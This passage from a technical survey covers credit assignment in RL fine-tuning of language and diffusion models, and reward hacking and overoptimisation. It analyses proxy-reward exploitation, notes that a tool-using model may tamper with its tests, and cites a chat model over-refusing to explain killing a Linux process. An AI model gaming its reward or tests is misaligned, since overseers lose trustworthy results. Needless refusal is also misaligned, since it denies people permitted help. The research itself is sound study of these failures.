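*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) built this measurement into PPO. It removed the value network and estimated each value from nine continuations. The model did not train on these continuations. To save computation, all the tokens in a reasoning step received the same advantage. The name comes from the "vine" variant of TRPO, a 2015 predecessor of PPO. TRPO's developers had pointed out that this variant needed resets to intermediate states, which few environments offered.

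The experiments used two models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and two sets of math problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on both sets, ahead of PPO, GRPO and several simpler methods, and its lead was larger on MATH. Each update took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and up to twice as long for the large one. But VinePPO needed far fewer updates, so it reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time PPO took for the small model and two thirds for the large one. Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned the training settings for PPO and used the same settings for VinePPO, which makes the comparison more convincing.

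The comparison with GRPO is less clear. Every method was trained on 64 answers per problem, but this count leaves out VinePPO's extra continuations. With the same computation, GRPO could have been run with larger groups.

VinePPO also reached higher test accuracy at any given training accuracy. This matters when good problems are scarce, because the model learns nothing more from a problem it always solves. More continuations also helped. Of the settings tried (one, three and nine), nine gave the best accuracy and the fastest training overall, even though each update took longer.

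### What was wrong with the value network

Wang and colleagues found flat value predictions in PPO, which could mean either that the network was poor or that the outcome really was undecided. Kazemnejad and colleagues ran a test that can distinguish these explanations, though on different models. They generated 256 continuations from each intermediate step and treated the average reward as the true value.

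PPO's value network looked well trained by the usual statistical measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variation in rewards. But its individual predictions were much less accurate, and the share within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to only about 65%. For most of training, the network was little better than chance at identifying which of five possible next steps, sampled from the same point, had the highest true value. A network can explain most of the variation just by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, but credit assignment requires comparing steps within one problem.

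The network's errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the network can rely on memorization there, while later steps vary more.

VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time, but they are less reliable when the outcome is uncertain. An average of nine continuations can't be within 0.05 of one half, because the nearest possible values are 4/9 and 5/9. Most of the accurate estimates must therefore come from states where success or failure is nearly certain. Such states are common, since most reasoning steps hardly changed the chance of success. That also helps explain why spreading credit evenly across steps works as well as it does, since its errors on steps that don't matter average out.

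### Conservative policy iteration

If only a few steps matter, measuring all of them wastes computation. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an algorithm gains by resetting only to states where a better action exists. The analysis starts from conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford introduced in 2002 and which underlies PPO and GRPO.

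Conservative policy iteration improves a policy π in three stages. It first picks states at random from those that π visits, tries a random action in each, and lets π finish the episode. It then fits these results with a function that predicts the value of every action, and defines a greedy policy π⁺ that always takes the action with the highest prediction. The last stage mixes the two policies:

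π_α = (1 − α)π + απ⁺

A small α keeps the update cautious. The algorithm measured its advantages in states that π visits, and a very different policy would visit other states, where the measurements may not apply. PPO's clipping has a similar purpose. If J is the expected total reward, H the number of steps, R_max the largest reward for one step, and 𝔸 the average advantage of the greedy actions over the states π visits, then

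J(π_α) − J(π) ≥ αH𝔸 − ½α²H³R_max

The first term is the gain if the new policy kept visiting the same states, and the second accounts for the change in which states it visits. The best choice is α = 𝔸/(H²R_max), which guarantees a gain of 𝔸²/(2HR_max). But 𝔸 is an average over all visited states, so if most of them leave no room for improvement, 𝔸 is small and 𝔸² is much smaller.

### An oracle for improvable states

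Samanta and colleagues call a state improvable if some action there has an advantage of at least τ. Let p be the share of visited states that are improvable. When the other states offer almost no improvement, the strongest guarantee an algorithm can rely on is 𝔸 ≥ pτ. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so detecting an effect of size pτ takes a number of samples proportional to 1/(pτ)².

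Now suppose an oracle can tell whether a state is improvable. The algorithm can then sample only from improvable states, where the effect has size τ, so the number of samples it needs is proportional to 1/τ², a factor of 1/p² fewer than without the oracle. It can also take larger steps, because it changes the policy only in those states. If 5% of states are improvable (p = 0.05), it needs 400 times fewer samples, and with the constants in the theorem, the guaranteed gain per update is ten times larger.

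The reduction applies to finishing episodes to see how they turn out, which is the compute-heavy part. To find each improvable state, the algorithm must still query the oracle on about 1/p states, or 20 in this example, and the theory assumes those queries take little compute.

Samanta and colleagues construct a small problem in which random resets need about this many samples, so a tighter analysis would not remove the gap. The theory covers only a single update and assumes an oracle that never errs. Its sample counts are also proportional to the number of possible actions, which is astronomically large when an action is a whole reasoning step, so the ratio between the two methods' counts is more useful than either count.

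### Random and self-located resets

Samanta and colleagues turned the two versions into training methods for language models. In both, the model writes its answer as a series of marked steps. The algorithm looks for a failed answer, resets to some point in it, and generates four continuations from there, alongside four ordinary answers from the prompt. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks the reset point at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) prompts the model with its failed answer and a statement that the result is wrong, has it give the number of the first faulty step, and resets to just before that step.

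The algorithm treats the reset point as a new prompt. It compares the four continuations with each other, as GRPO does, and leaves the shared prefix out of the update. Unlike VinePPO, both methods train on the continuations, so the extra generation serves two purposes. But they examine only one point in each failed answer, and every token after that point still gets equal credit.

The four-step example shows why the choice of reset point matters. Just before step 3, the chance of success is 0.6, and four continuations include both successes and failures 84% of the time. One step later, the chance of success is 0.1, and four continuations include both only 34% of the time. Otherwise all four get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. When a long answer goes wrong early, a random reset usually comes after the mistake. If the first mistake is in step 5 of 17, 12 of the 17 possible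 reset points leave it in the prefix.

In the main experiment, Samanta and colleagues trained two models on 400 olympiad mathematics problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. SRPO had the best result on seven of the ten with Qwen2.5-14B and on six with OLMo-3-7B. The table gives scores on four of the benchmarks, averaged over three training runs.

| Model and training | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | Materials science | Physics |
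|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 71.4 | 65.8 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| Qwen, GRPO | 69.5 | 66.1 | 29.4 | 26.9 |
| Qwen, RRPO | 69.6 | 77.7 | 37.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen, SRPO | 74.9 | 80.6 | 39.3 | 45.5 |
| OLMo, before training | 55.0 | 72.2 | 44.6 | 45.4 |
| OLMo, GRPO | 62.0 | 72.3 | 51.3 | 42.3 |
| OLMo, RRPO | 68.1 | 56.9 | 37.9 | 33.9 |
| OLMo, SRPO | 66.6 | 74.8 | 55.9 | 54.5 |

Random resets did no better than GRPO on average, but the results depended on the model. RRPO was well ahead on three of these benchmarks with Qwen and well behind on the same three with OLMo. Some scores also varied widely between runs. For instance, SRPO's physics score with Qwen had a standard deviation of 12 points.

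Qwen improved mainly on science and common-sense questions, even though it was trained on olympiad problems. On new olympiad problems, it scored 26.0 before training, 25.0 after GRPO and 25.5 after SRPO. Part of the benefit may therefore come from something more general than better mathematics, such as handling the step-by-step format more reliably.

On 383 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SRPO reached a higher pass rate than GRPO and got to any given pass rate two to three times faster, while random resets performed about as well as GRPO. The model was trained and tested on the same problems, with some of each program's tests held back, so the results measure how fast it learns those problems. SRPO generated only 8% more tokens than GRPO, but its training took 51% longer because it must find the faulty step before generating continuations. If "faster" refers to the number of updates,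 the speedup in training time is 1.3 to 2 times.

### How well models find their own mistakes

SRPO uses the model itself as the oracle, and the model often chooses the wrong reset point. Samanta and colleagues compared its choices on programming problems with those of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. About half of SRPO's resets went to a point at or before the first mistake, leaving a clean prefix, while the rest kept the mistake. At least one of four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases with a clean prefix and 16.3% of cases with a faulty one. Some of this gap may arise because problems where a model finds its mistakes more easily are also easier for it to correct.

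The model can recover from a faulty prefix by noticing the error later, but most resets in this experiment provided no learning signal because all four continuations had the same outcome. The share of such resets fell from 87.5% at the first update to 65.6% at the eleventh and last. Meanwhile, the success rate of a single continuation rose from 3.9% to 12.5%, so the method became more useful as the model got better at recovering from errors.

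The ordinary answers from the prompt also mattered. When Samanta and colleagues made all eight samples continuations, from either one reset point or two, the method did worse on most benchmarks than with the even split.

### Why language-model training usually has no critic

The standard algorithms in most of reinforcement learning use a critic, or value network, but the default in language-model training is now GRPO and related methods, which have no critic. Yang and colleagues give two reasons in their survey of reinforcement learning for language models. First, a trainer can generate many answers to the same prompt without any outside interaction, so averaging over samples can replace a learned estimate. Second, a critic takes a lot of memory, which Kazemnejad and colleagues put at 112 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters, including what the optimiser needs.

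*GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) describes a third reason. The policy begins fine-tuning with what it learned in pretraining, but the critic has never estimated that policy's chance of success. It has to learn to do so from one reward per answer while the policy keeps changing.

The case for a critic gets stronger as answers get longer. A critic can value every prefix of an answer in one pass, while the number of tokens needed for continuations grows with the square of the length. PPO normally combines the critic's values through generalized advantage estimation. Write δ_t for the change in predicted value at step t, with the actual reward replacing the prediction at the end. The advantage of step t is

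A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 0, the estimate depends entirely on the critic. With λ = 1, the sum reduces to the final reward minus the value before step t. In the four-step example, a perfect critic would give the measured credits from the table at λ = 0, and −0.5, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.1 at λ = 1. The harmless second step still gets −0.6 at λ = 1 because its estimate includes the effects of all later steps.

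Intermediate values of λ balance the critic's errors against this noise, but in long answers they pass little credit back to early tokens. At λ = 0.95, a change in the critic's estimate counts for only 0.6% of its size in the credit given to a token 100 positions earlier. If the estimate doesn't drop until the end of a wrong answer, the tokens that caused the mistake get almost no blame. Two versions of PPO, VC-PPO and VAPO, address this decay and the critic's poor starting point. Yang and colleagues consider them evidence that a critic clearly helps on long reasoning tasks.

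Researchers have kept working on the critic since then. *TPPO* (2026) improves how the value function learns without sampling extra continuations or labeling individual steps, and it describes a recent method that trains the critic with classification instead of regression. SPPO uses only one value per prompt and did better than standard PPO, which suggests that bad per-token values can be worse than none.

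### Cheaper substitutes

Some methods try to improve on even credit without a critic or extra continuations. GRPO's baseline is the average reward from the prompt, which is the wrong value for most later prefixes. Parthasarathi and colleagues bound this error by the probability that an answer would already have ended by that token. This bound can hold only on average, because in the four-step example the value falls from 0.5 to 0.1 at a point where no answer has ended.

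Their method, GRPO-λ, uses an eligibility trace, which passes a signal back to earlier actions with a weight that shrinks by a factor λ per step. The signal is ordinarily a change in the critic's predictions, but GRPO-λ has no critic, so it uses the answer's overall advantage at every token. Before clipping, the weights therefore depend only on a token's position. With λ = 0.99 and a 1,000-token answer, early tokens accumulate about 100 times the weight of the last one, regardless of where the mistake occurred.

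GRPO-λ still beat GRPO by more than 3 points on average over five mathematics benchmarks, and by 4.5 points for a model with 7 billion parameters, with no noticeable increase in training time. However, Parthasarathi and colleagues report that all their variants beat GRPO, including one that gives the most weight to late tokens instead of early ones. If opposite weightings both help, the gain probably doesn't come from identifying the steps that mattered.

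Tree methods measure credit at many prefixes while reusing generated text among them. For example, a tree that branches four ways at the start of the answer, again after one third, and again after two thirds has 64 endings but requires only 84 segments, the length of 28 full answers. The average reward below each branching point estimates the value there, and the model can train on every branch. However, the 64 answers share only four beginnings, so they are less varied than 64 independent ones.

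SPO-Tree, a method of this kind, branches either after a set number of tokens or where the model is unsure of the next token. In Samanta and colleagues' experiments, it scored about the same as GRPO overall. TreePO also generates answers as a tree, and stops unpromising branches early. Yang and colleagues' TEMPO needs no extra generation, because it builds a tree from the prefixes that ordinary answers to the same prompt already share. It assigns extra credit where two answers diverge. How much this helps depends on how long the answers stay identical. If two answers agree on each token with probability 0.9, they share only nine tokens on average, and after they diverge each prefix has only one sampled continuation.

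### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution rather than only the whole solution. The first large one was trained on human labels for every step. To avoid the cost of human labeling, later researchers generated continuations from each step and used their success rate as the label. VinePPO measures the same success rate, but a process reward model learns to predict it, so it can score the steps of new solutions without generating more continuations.

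Human labels record whether a step is correct, while labels from continuations reflect whether a particular model tends to succeed from there. A correct but difficult approach can get a low success rate because the model can't complete it, and a wrong step can get a high one because the model usually corrects the error. Yang and colleagues cite work in which labels from continuations were often worse than human labels, and combining the two gave better results.

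Even with accurate scores, a trainer that adds them up as rewards would teach the model to pad its solutions. In the four-step example, each extra harmless step after step 1 would earn another 0.6. Adding up the differences between successive scores avoids this, because the intermediate scores cancel and the total depends only on the first and last scores.

A process reward model is most useful when continuations are too long to generate in bulk, or when it will also guide search at generation time. But the success rates it stores depend on the model that produced the continuations, so they go out of date as training changes the policy. VinePPO measures them again at each update.

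### Credit among denoising steps

Diffusion models allow the same measurement. The sampler can return to a noisy array, finish the image several times with different noise, and average the rewards. With nine continuations from each array in a 50-step process, judging one image would take as much computation as generating 230. A standard flow model adds no fresh noise, so each array leads to only one image and the measured credit of every step is zero.

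DDPO and similar methods avoid the expense by giving every denoising step the final reward. Dai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *VARD*, train a value network instead. It takes a noisy array and predicts the reward of the finished image, and it learns by minimising the squared error

( r(x₀, c) − V(x_t, c) )²

over complete runs of the pretrained model. The best possible prediction is the average reward of all the images that could follow. A well-trained value network therefore avoids the error that comes from scoring the denoiser's blurry current guess.

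Fine-tuning then adjusts each denoising step to increase

V(x_{t−1}, c) − η‖x_{t−1} − x⁰_{t−1}‖²

where x⁰_{t−1} is the reference model's output for the same step and η sets the strength of the penalty. The value network is differentiable even when the reward is not, so each step gets a gradient of its own and the optimiser doesn't have to backpropagate through a long chain of steps. Dai and colleagues used the method to make a protein generator produce more sheet-like structures, which it had rarely done before, and to control the file size of images.

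Dai and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a human-preference reward and tested it on new prompts. The score rose from 0.270 to 0.359, compared with 0.347 for DRaFT with only the last step differentiated and 0.354 for DRaFT's best version. So the value network brings only a small improvement when the reward is differentiable. It also uses extra memory, needs training before fine-tuning starts, and must stay accurate as the image model changes. They name the value network's accuracy as the main limitation. VARD uses an ordinary average of rewards, but the exact optimum under a KL penalty requires the soft value, so VARD doesn't aim at the tilted distribution.

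### Whether every denoising step needs training

Another way to reduce the problem is to leave some steps out of training. *Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng et al., 2026) argues that the earliest steps are too noisy to be judged well by the final reward, and that little is left to change by the last ones. Its method, AdaScope, tracks the denoiser's current guess at the finished image. Training starts at the step where the guess's match with the prompt changes at a steady rate, and stops once the guess's reward also changes at a steady rate. On average, AdaScope trained on steps 5 to 32.

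The table shows how many hours four methods took to reach a target score with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using either all the steps or only those AdaScope selected. D3PO and TDPO are also methods for fine-tuning diffusion models.

| Method | PickScore of 22, all steps | PickScore of 22, selected steps | Aesthetic score of 7, all steps | Aesthetic score of 7, selected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 13.2 | 5.4 | 12.3 | 5.2 |
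| DPOK | 14.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 | 7.0 |
| D3PO | 15.9 | 9.1 | 19.7 | 13.5 |
| TDPO | 12.7 | 7.1 | 9.5 | 4.4 |

DDPO reached the first target about 2.5 times faster. Each batch ran 1.7 times faster because it trained fewer steps, and the rest of the speedup came from needing fewer batches. Images for the same prompt were also more varied at the same score. The omitted steps were therefore contributing more noise than useful signal, at least when credit was split evenly across steps.

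A second method from the same group, described in *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026), rewards early steps for moving away from the starting noise, middle steps for the final reward plus some exploration, and late steps for staying close to the pretrained model's output. Training took 10.4 hours to reach a PickScore of 22.2 with none of these rewards, 9.0 hours with only the middle one and 6.6 hours with all three. The middle reward also accounted for most of the gain in aesthetic score. But the early and late rewards change the objective and don't measure how much a step contributed to the final image, so the faster training is weaker evidence about credit assignment.

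Neither result shows that early steps are unimportant. Lee and colleagues got better results by drawing more samples for early steps. But they tested whether the right objects appear in the right places, while AdaScope's main tests used aesthetic and preference scores, which depend more on later steps. Because all the steps share one network, AdaScope's training on the middle steps also changes the early ones.

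## Reward hacking when only the reward can be wrong

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy reward while the quality the designers wanted stays flat or falls. In model-based reinforcement learning, a related problem occurs when planners exploit errors in a learned dynamics model. When the dynamics are known, those errors are absent, so the optimiser can exploit only errors in the reward.

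### Exploiting a learned dynamics model

A planner that uses a learned dynamics model picks the actions with the highest predicted reward. Some predictions are too high because the model is wrong, and picking the highest prediction favours these errors. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) calls this model exploitation. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent may seek out the few states where the model is wrong, so even a model that is right almost everywhere can cause trouble.

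Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, show this happening with a simulated running robot. After five episodes of training, their planner found action sequences with high predicted rewards that did much worse when the robot carried them out. They countered this by penalising transitions unlike those in the training data. The penalty raised the average total reward from 10,955 to 13,052 when added to a well-trained set of dynamics models, although individual results varied by almost 3,000 in either direction. The penalty didn't help on tasks with only a few action dimensions.

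Exploitation does not always occur in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on one control task, probably because its planner plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step.

A dynamics model can also look accurate but be bad for planning. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues started with a model that a planner used to balance a pole on a cart, earning a reward of 176. They then adjusted the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the planner's reward without making the predictions worse. The reward fell to 98, while the model's score on held-out predictions improved slightly. They call the general problem objective mismatch, because developers train the model to predict well but then use it to earn reward.

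### From dynamics to rewards

If a tuned language model gets a high proxy reward but people dislike its answers, the reward is wrong, because the model did produce the answers that were scored. With a robot, engineers would also have to check whether it moved as predicted.

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) extends objective mismatch to RLHF. Reward model training, policy training and final evaluation each measure success differently, and success on one doesn't guarantee success on the next. Reward models typically agree with only 60% to 75% of held-out human choices. One example in the paper is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. Lambert and Calandra suggest that reward models score certain phrases, such as safety warnings, too highly, and that training exploits this.

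An automatic checker can be a proxy too. GenEval checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right arrangement, but not whether it has a sensible background. A program can pass its tests and still be wrong, and a model with access to tools may be able to tamper with the tests.

### A rare flaw

Suppose a reward model wrongly gives a reward of 12 to a kind of worthless answer that the reference model produces once in 10,000 attempts, and gives a reward of 1 to everything else. The tilted distribution multiplies the odds of the worthless answer by exp(11/β). At β = 1 that factor is about 59,900, so the odds become roughly 6 to 1 and the optimal policy produces the worthless answer 86% of the time. At β = 2 the factor is about 245 and the share is 2.4%.

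Suppose a developer uses best-of-64 on the same reward model. A set of 64 samples includes the flaw 0.6% of the time, so the developer would probably conclude that the reward model works well.

| Method | Share of worthless answers |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.01% |
| Best-of-64 | 0.6% |
| Exact optimum, β = 2 | 2.4% |
| Exact optimum, β = 1.5 | 13% |
| Exact optimum, β = 1 | 86% |
| Best-of-30,000 | 95% |

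Weak search can therefore hide a bad reward that better planning would expose, so improving the optimiser can make the outputs worse even if the reward model stays the same. This conclusion is derived from the formulas, not from measurements.

Resets could expose the flaw sooner if the reward model's score for unfinished text rises with each token of a phrase that exploits the flaw. A search can then build the phrase one token at a time, as with the correct answer in the 20-token example. For a phrase of four tokens, each with a probability of 1/10, this takes about 40 draws instead of 10,000.

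Fine-tuning is also more likely to find a rare flaw than its small groups suggest. If the flaw is equally common on all prompts, a run that generates 100,000 answers will include it about ten times. In a group of 64 with one flawed answer, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 7.9 and each of the others −0.13. If the model applies what it learns from this to other prompts, the flaw will soon stop being rare.

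### Overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of reward hacking. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimised a language model against each proxy with best-of-N or PPO. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

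Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed

best-of-N: d(a − b·d)

PPO: d(a − b·log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-N with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000.

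Larger proxies and more training data both gave higher gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxy did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but exploited the proxy to about the same extent. PPO used much more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. They looked more alike at equal proxy scores, though PPO eventually reached a higher gold score.

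Random noise in the reward can't explain the fall in the gold score by itself. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points above average on the proxy then score, on average, 1 point above average on the gold score. Half the apparent gain is noise, but the average gold score still rises with the proxy score. For it to fall, the errors must have a different distribution or be tied to features that make answers worse, like the flaw in the example.

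Overoptimization also occurs in methods that drop the separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

### How much optimisation the data can support

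Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far optimisation should go with a given amount of preference data. They assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that no method can raise the average true reward by more than

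σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the current prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and even the best of 2M normal draws is only about σ√(2 log 2M) above average. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

They tested the data limit with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold score grew roughly with √(log M) in every setting, although log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The practical advice is to let the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, because going further can't add to the guaranteed gain and risks exploiting the proxy.

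A more accurate reward model is not always better for training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used these judges to train other models to write stories with online DPO. Some judges gave a verdict immediately and others reasoned first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writing model trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak rating.

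When the judges and writers had 4 billion parameters, the writer trained with the immediate judge peaked at 961 points and the writer trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803, on a scale like the one used to rate chess players. By step 460, the writer trained with the reasoning judge had fallen to 501, and a writer trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge was at 542. This resembles the pole-balancing result, where planning worked much worse with a model whose predictions were slightly better. However, the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. A limited follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive.

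### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can fail if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error grows.

Suppose the proxy overrates an answer by more than t with probability 1/t², for large t. Errors above a million then occur once in 10¹² answers. A policy that raises this rate to one in 100,000, and otherwise copies the reference model, gains at least 10 points of average proxy reward with a KL divergence of about 0.00015. Targeting still larger errors can raise the average proxy reward by any amount while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Almost all the answers are the same as the reference model's, so they are no better on average.

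This is impossible when the error has a light tail. For example, if the error exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ, raising the average error by 10 points requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6.

The proof for language models relies on deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the finished text. These transitions let a policy reach the tilted distribution, but they also let it carry out this exploit.

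Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, reducing β towards zero raises average quality without limit. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. On ordinary chatbot answers, the larger model, Starling 7B, gave scores that were close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that exploited this model, but found only modest rewards, on text that the chatbot would almost never write. Using the best of these sequences 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 for a reward gain of less than 0.03.

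These tests make the heavy-tailed failure look unlikely for those models. They don't rule out other failures, because Kwa and colleagues expect real errors to depend on quality. The rare flaw still dominates at β = 1, even though its reward is bounded and so has the lightest possible tail.

### The penalty and the timing of hacking

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) found in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* that, for image models, the KL penalty mainly changes how soon hacking appears. Reward rose more slowly with the penalty, but when runs with and without it reached similar rewards, their images showed similar problems, such as missing backgrounds and repeated styles. They judged this by eye, so the penalty may have had effects too small to see.

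Gao and colleagues had found much the same for text. In their PPO runs, the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty's strength, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They warned that this result could be sensitive to training settings.

The rare flaw shows why this can happen. If the policy writes the worthless answer with probability q, its average proxy reward is 1 + 11q, so any two policies with the same average proxy reward write that answer equally often. The penalty determines how high the average goes, but it can't change how the policy raises it, because only the worthless answer scores more than 1.

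A penalty can help more when good answers can also get a high reward. Among answers with equal rewards, the tilted distribution favours good ones over flawed ones if the reference model does. Without a penalty, the objective does not distinguish between them, although training still starts from the reference model.

### Loss of diversity

Reward fine-tuning can also make outputs less varied. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this partly to the optimum. At β = 0.01, a reward 0.05 higher multiplies an image's odds by 148. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring image, if there is only one. This would happen even with a perfect reward, so a loss of diversity doesn't prove that the reward is wrong.

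The other cause is the training process. The penalty's gradient comes from images that the current policy generates, so once a kind of image disappears from the samples, the penalty no longer pushes the policy to bring it back. A model can therefore end up less varied than the tilted distribution for its β.

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw legible text, using GRPO without a KL penalty. The legibility score rose from 0.58 to 0.93, while their measure of diversity fell from 21.8 to 18.2. The score from HPSv3, a human-preference model not used in training, fell from 9.70 to 8.11. The images had blurred backgrounds and visible noise, so in this case quality fell along with diversity.

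Yan and colleagues attribute such problems to giving every denoising step the same reward. This explanation is incomplete, because before clipping, uniform credit only adds noise to the gradient and can't make a bad image optimal. The noise may still affect which of several high-scoring images the policy learns to produce.

### Do pathwise gradients hack faster?

Pathwise gradients usually raise a differentiable reward faster, so they also start to overoptimise it sooner. Whether they do more damage at the same reward is less clear.

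The two gradients agree on average only when the calculation is exact, and practical methods approximate it. For example, differentiating through only the last few denoising steps may make textures easy to exploit. Dai and colleagues show an example in which backpropagating the reward without a KL penalty produced images of texture-like noise.

In the most relevant comparison, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise an aesthetic score (*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*). DRaFT and another pathwise method, ReFL, reached high scores, but their images matched the prompts much less well and became less varied. DDPO, a score-function method, also lost diversity quickly and never reached a comparable score. The experiment therefore doesn't compare the two kinds of gradient at the same high reward.

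A second experiment limited how many true aesthetic scores each method could query. The pathwise methods trained their own network to predict the score and differentiated that network. ImageReward measures agreement with the prompt. SQDF is the method Kang and colleagues propose.

| Method | Gradient | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | Score-function | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
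| SEIKO-UCB | Pathwise | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.32 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | Pathwise | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SQDF-UCB | Pathwise | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.54 |

PPO's images matched their prompts poorly even at a much lower aesthetic score, so a score-function gradient doesn't prevent reward hacking by itself. SQDF uses a pathwise gradient and had the best result in every column, so pathwise gradients don't always lead to hacking. A fair test would change only the gradient estimator, keep the model, reward and KL penalty the same, and compare the images at several matched reward levels.

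### Pessimism about uncertain rewards

Boney and colleagues penalized unfamiliar transitions, and a trainer can similarly lower the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain. One way is to train several reward models and use the lowest score. If one of five models gives the rare flaw a 12 and the others give it a 1, the lowest score is 1 and the policy gains nothing from the flaw. This doesn't help if all five models learned the same mistake from the same data, because they would all give the flaw a 12.

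The evidence is encouraging but limited. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers in which pessimism or ensembles reduced overoptimisation. One, by Eisenstein and colleagues, is subtitled "Reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Aouad and colleagues also cite a proof that, when the data cover good answers well enough, a pessimistic method can succeed where trusting the best-fitting reward model fails.

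Another approach is to correct the learned model where the optimiser has exploited its errors. In robotics, engineers run the plan, record what happened and retrain the dynamics model. For rewards, trainers can ask people to judge the tuned model's outputs and then retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, but each round brings less improvement. Known dynamics let a trainer generate any suspicious output immediately, but a person still has to judge it.

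### Gated penalties

GARDO (He et al.) applies the KL penalty only to images whose reward looks suspicious. It ranks each image in a batch by the proxy reward and by two other reward models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 20% on the others is probably exploiting the proxy. The penalty applies to roughly the 10% of images with the largest gaps between these rankings. GARDO also gives extra credit to good images that differ from others in their group, and periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy.

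The table shows results after 2,000 training steps with GenEval as the proxy reward. The run with an ordinary KL penalty also omitted GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which by itself slightly reduced hacking.

| Method | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
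| GARDO without the diversity credit | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

At the same GenEval score, GARDO avoided most of the damage caused by unpenalised GRPO. Its HPSv3 score was still below the original model's, and the ordinary penalty gave a higher HPSv3 score but a smaller gain on GenEval. The diversity figure somewhat overstates GARDO's performance, because training rewards the same kind of distance between images that the measure uses. He and colleagues also report gains on two other scores, but these are not independent tests because GARDO uses those two reward models to decide which images to penalise.

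Replacing the reference model is risky because rounds of KL-penalised training compound. In the rare-flaw example, a second exact round at β = 2 raises the share of worthless answers from 2.4% to 86%. GARDO therefore depends on its gate to catch the flaw, which it can do only if the two other reward models don't share it.

### Several rewards at once

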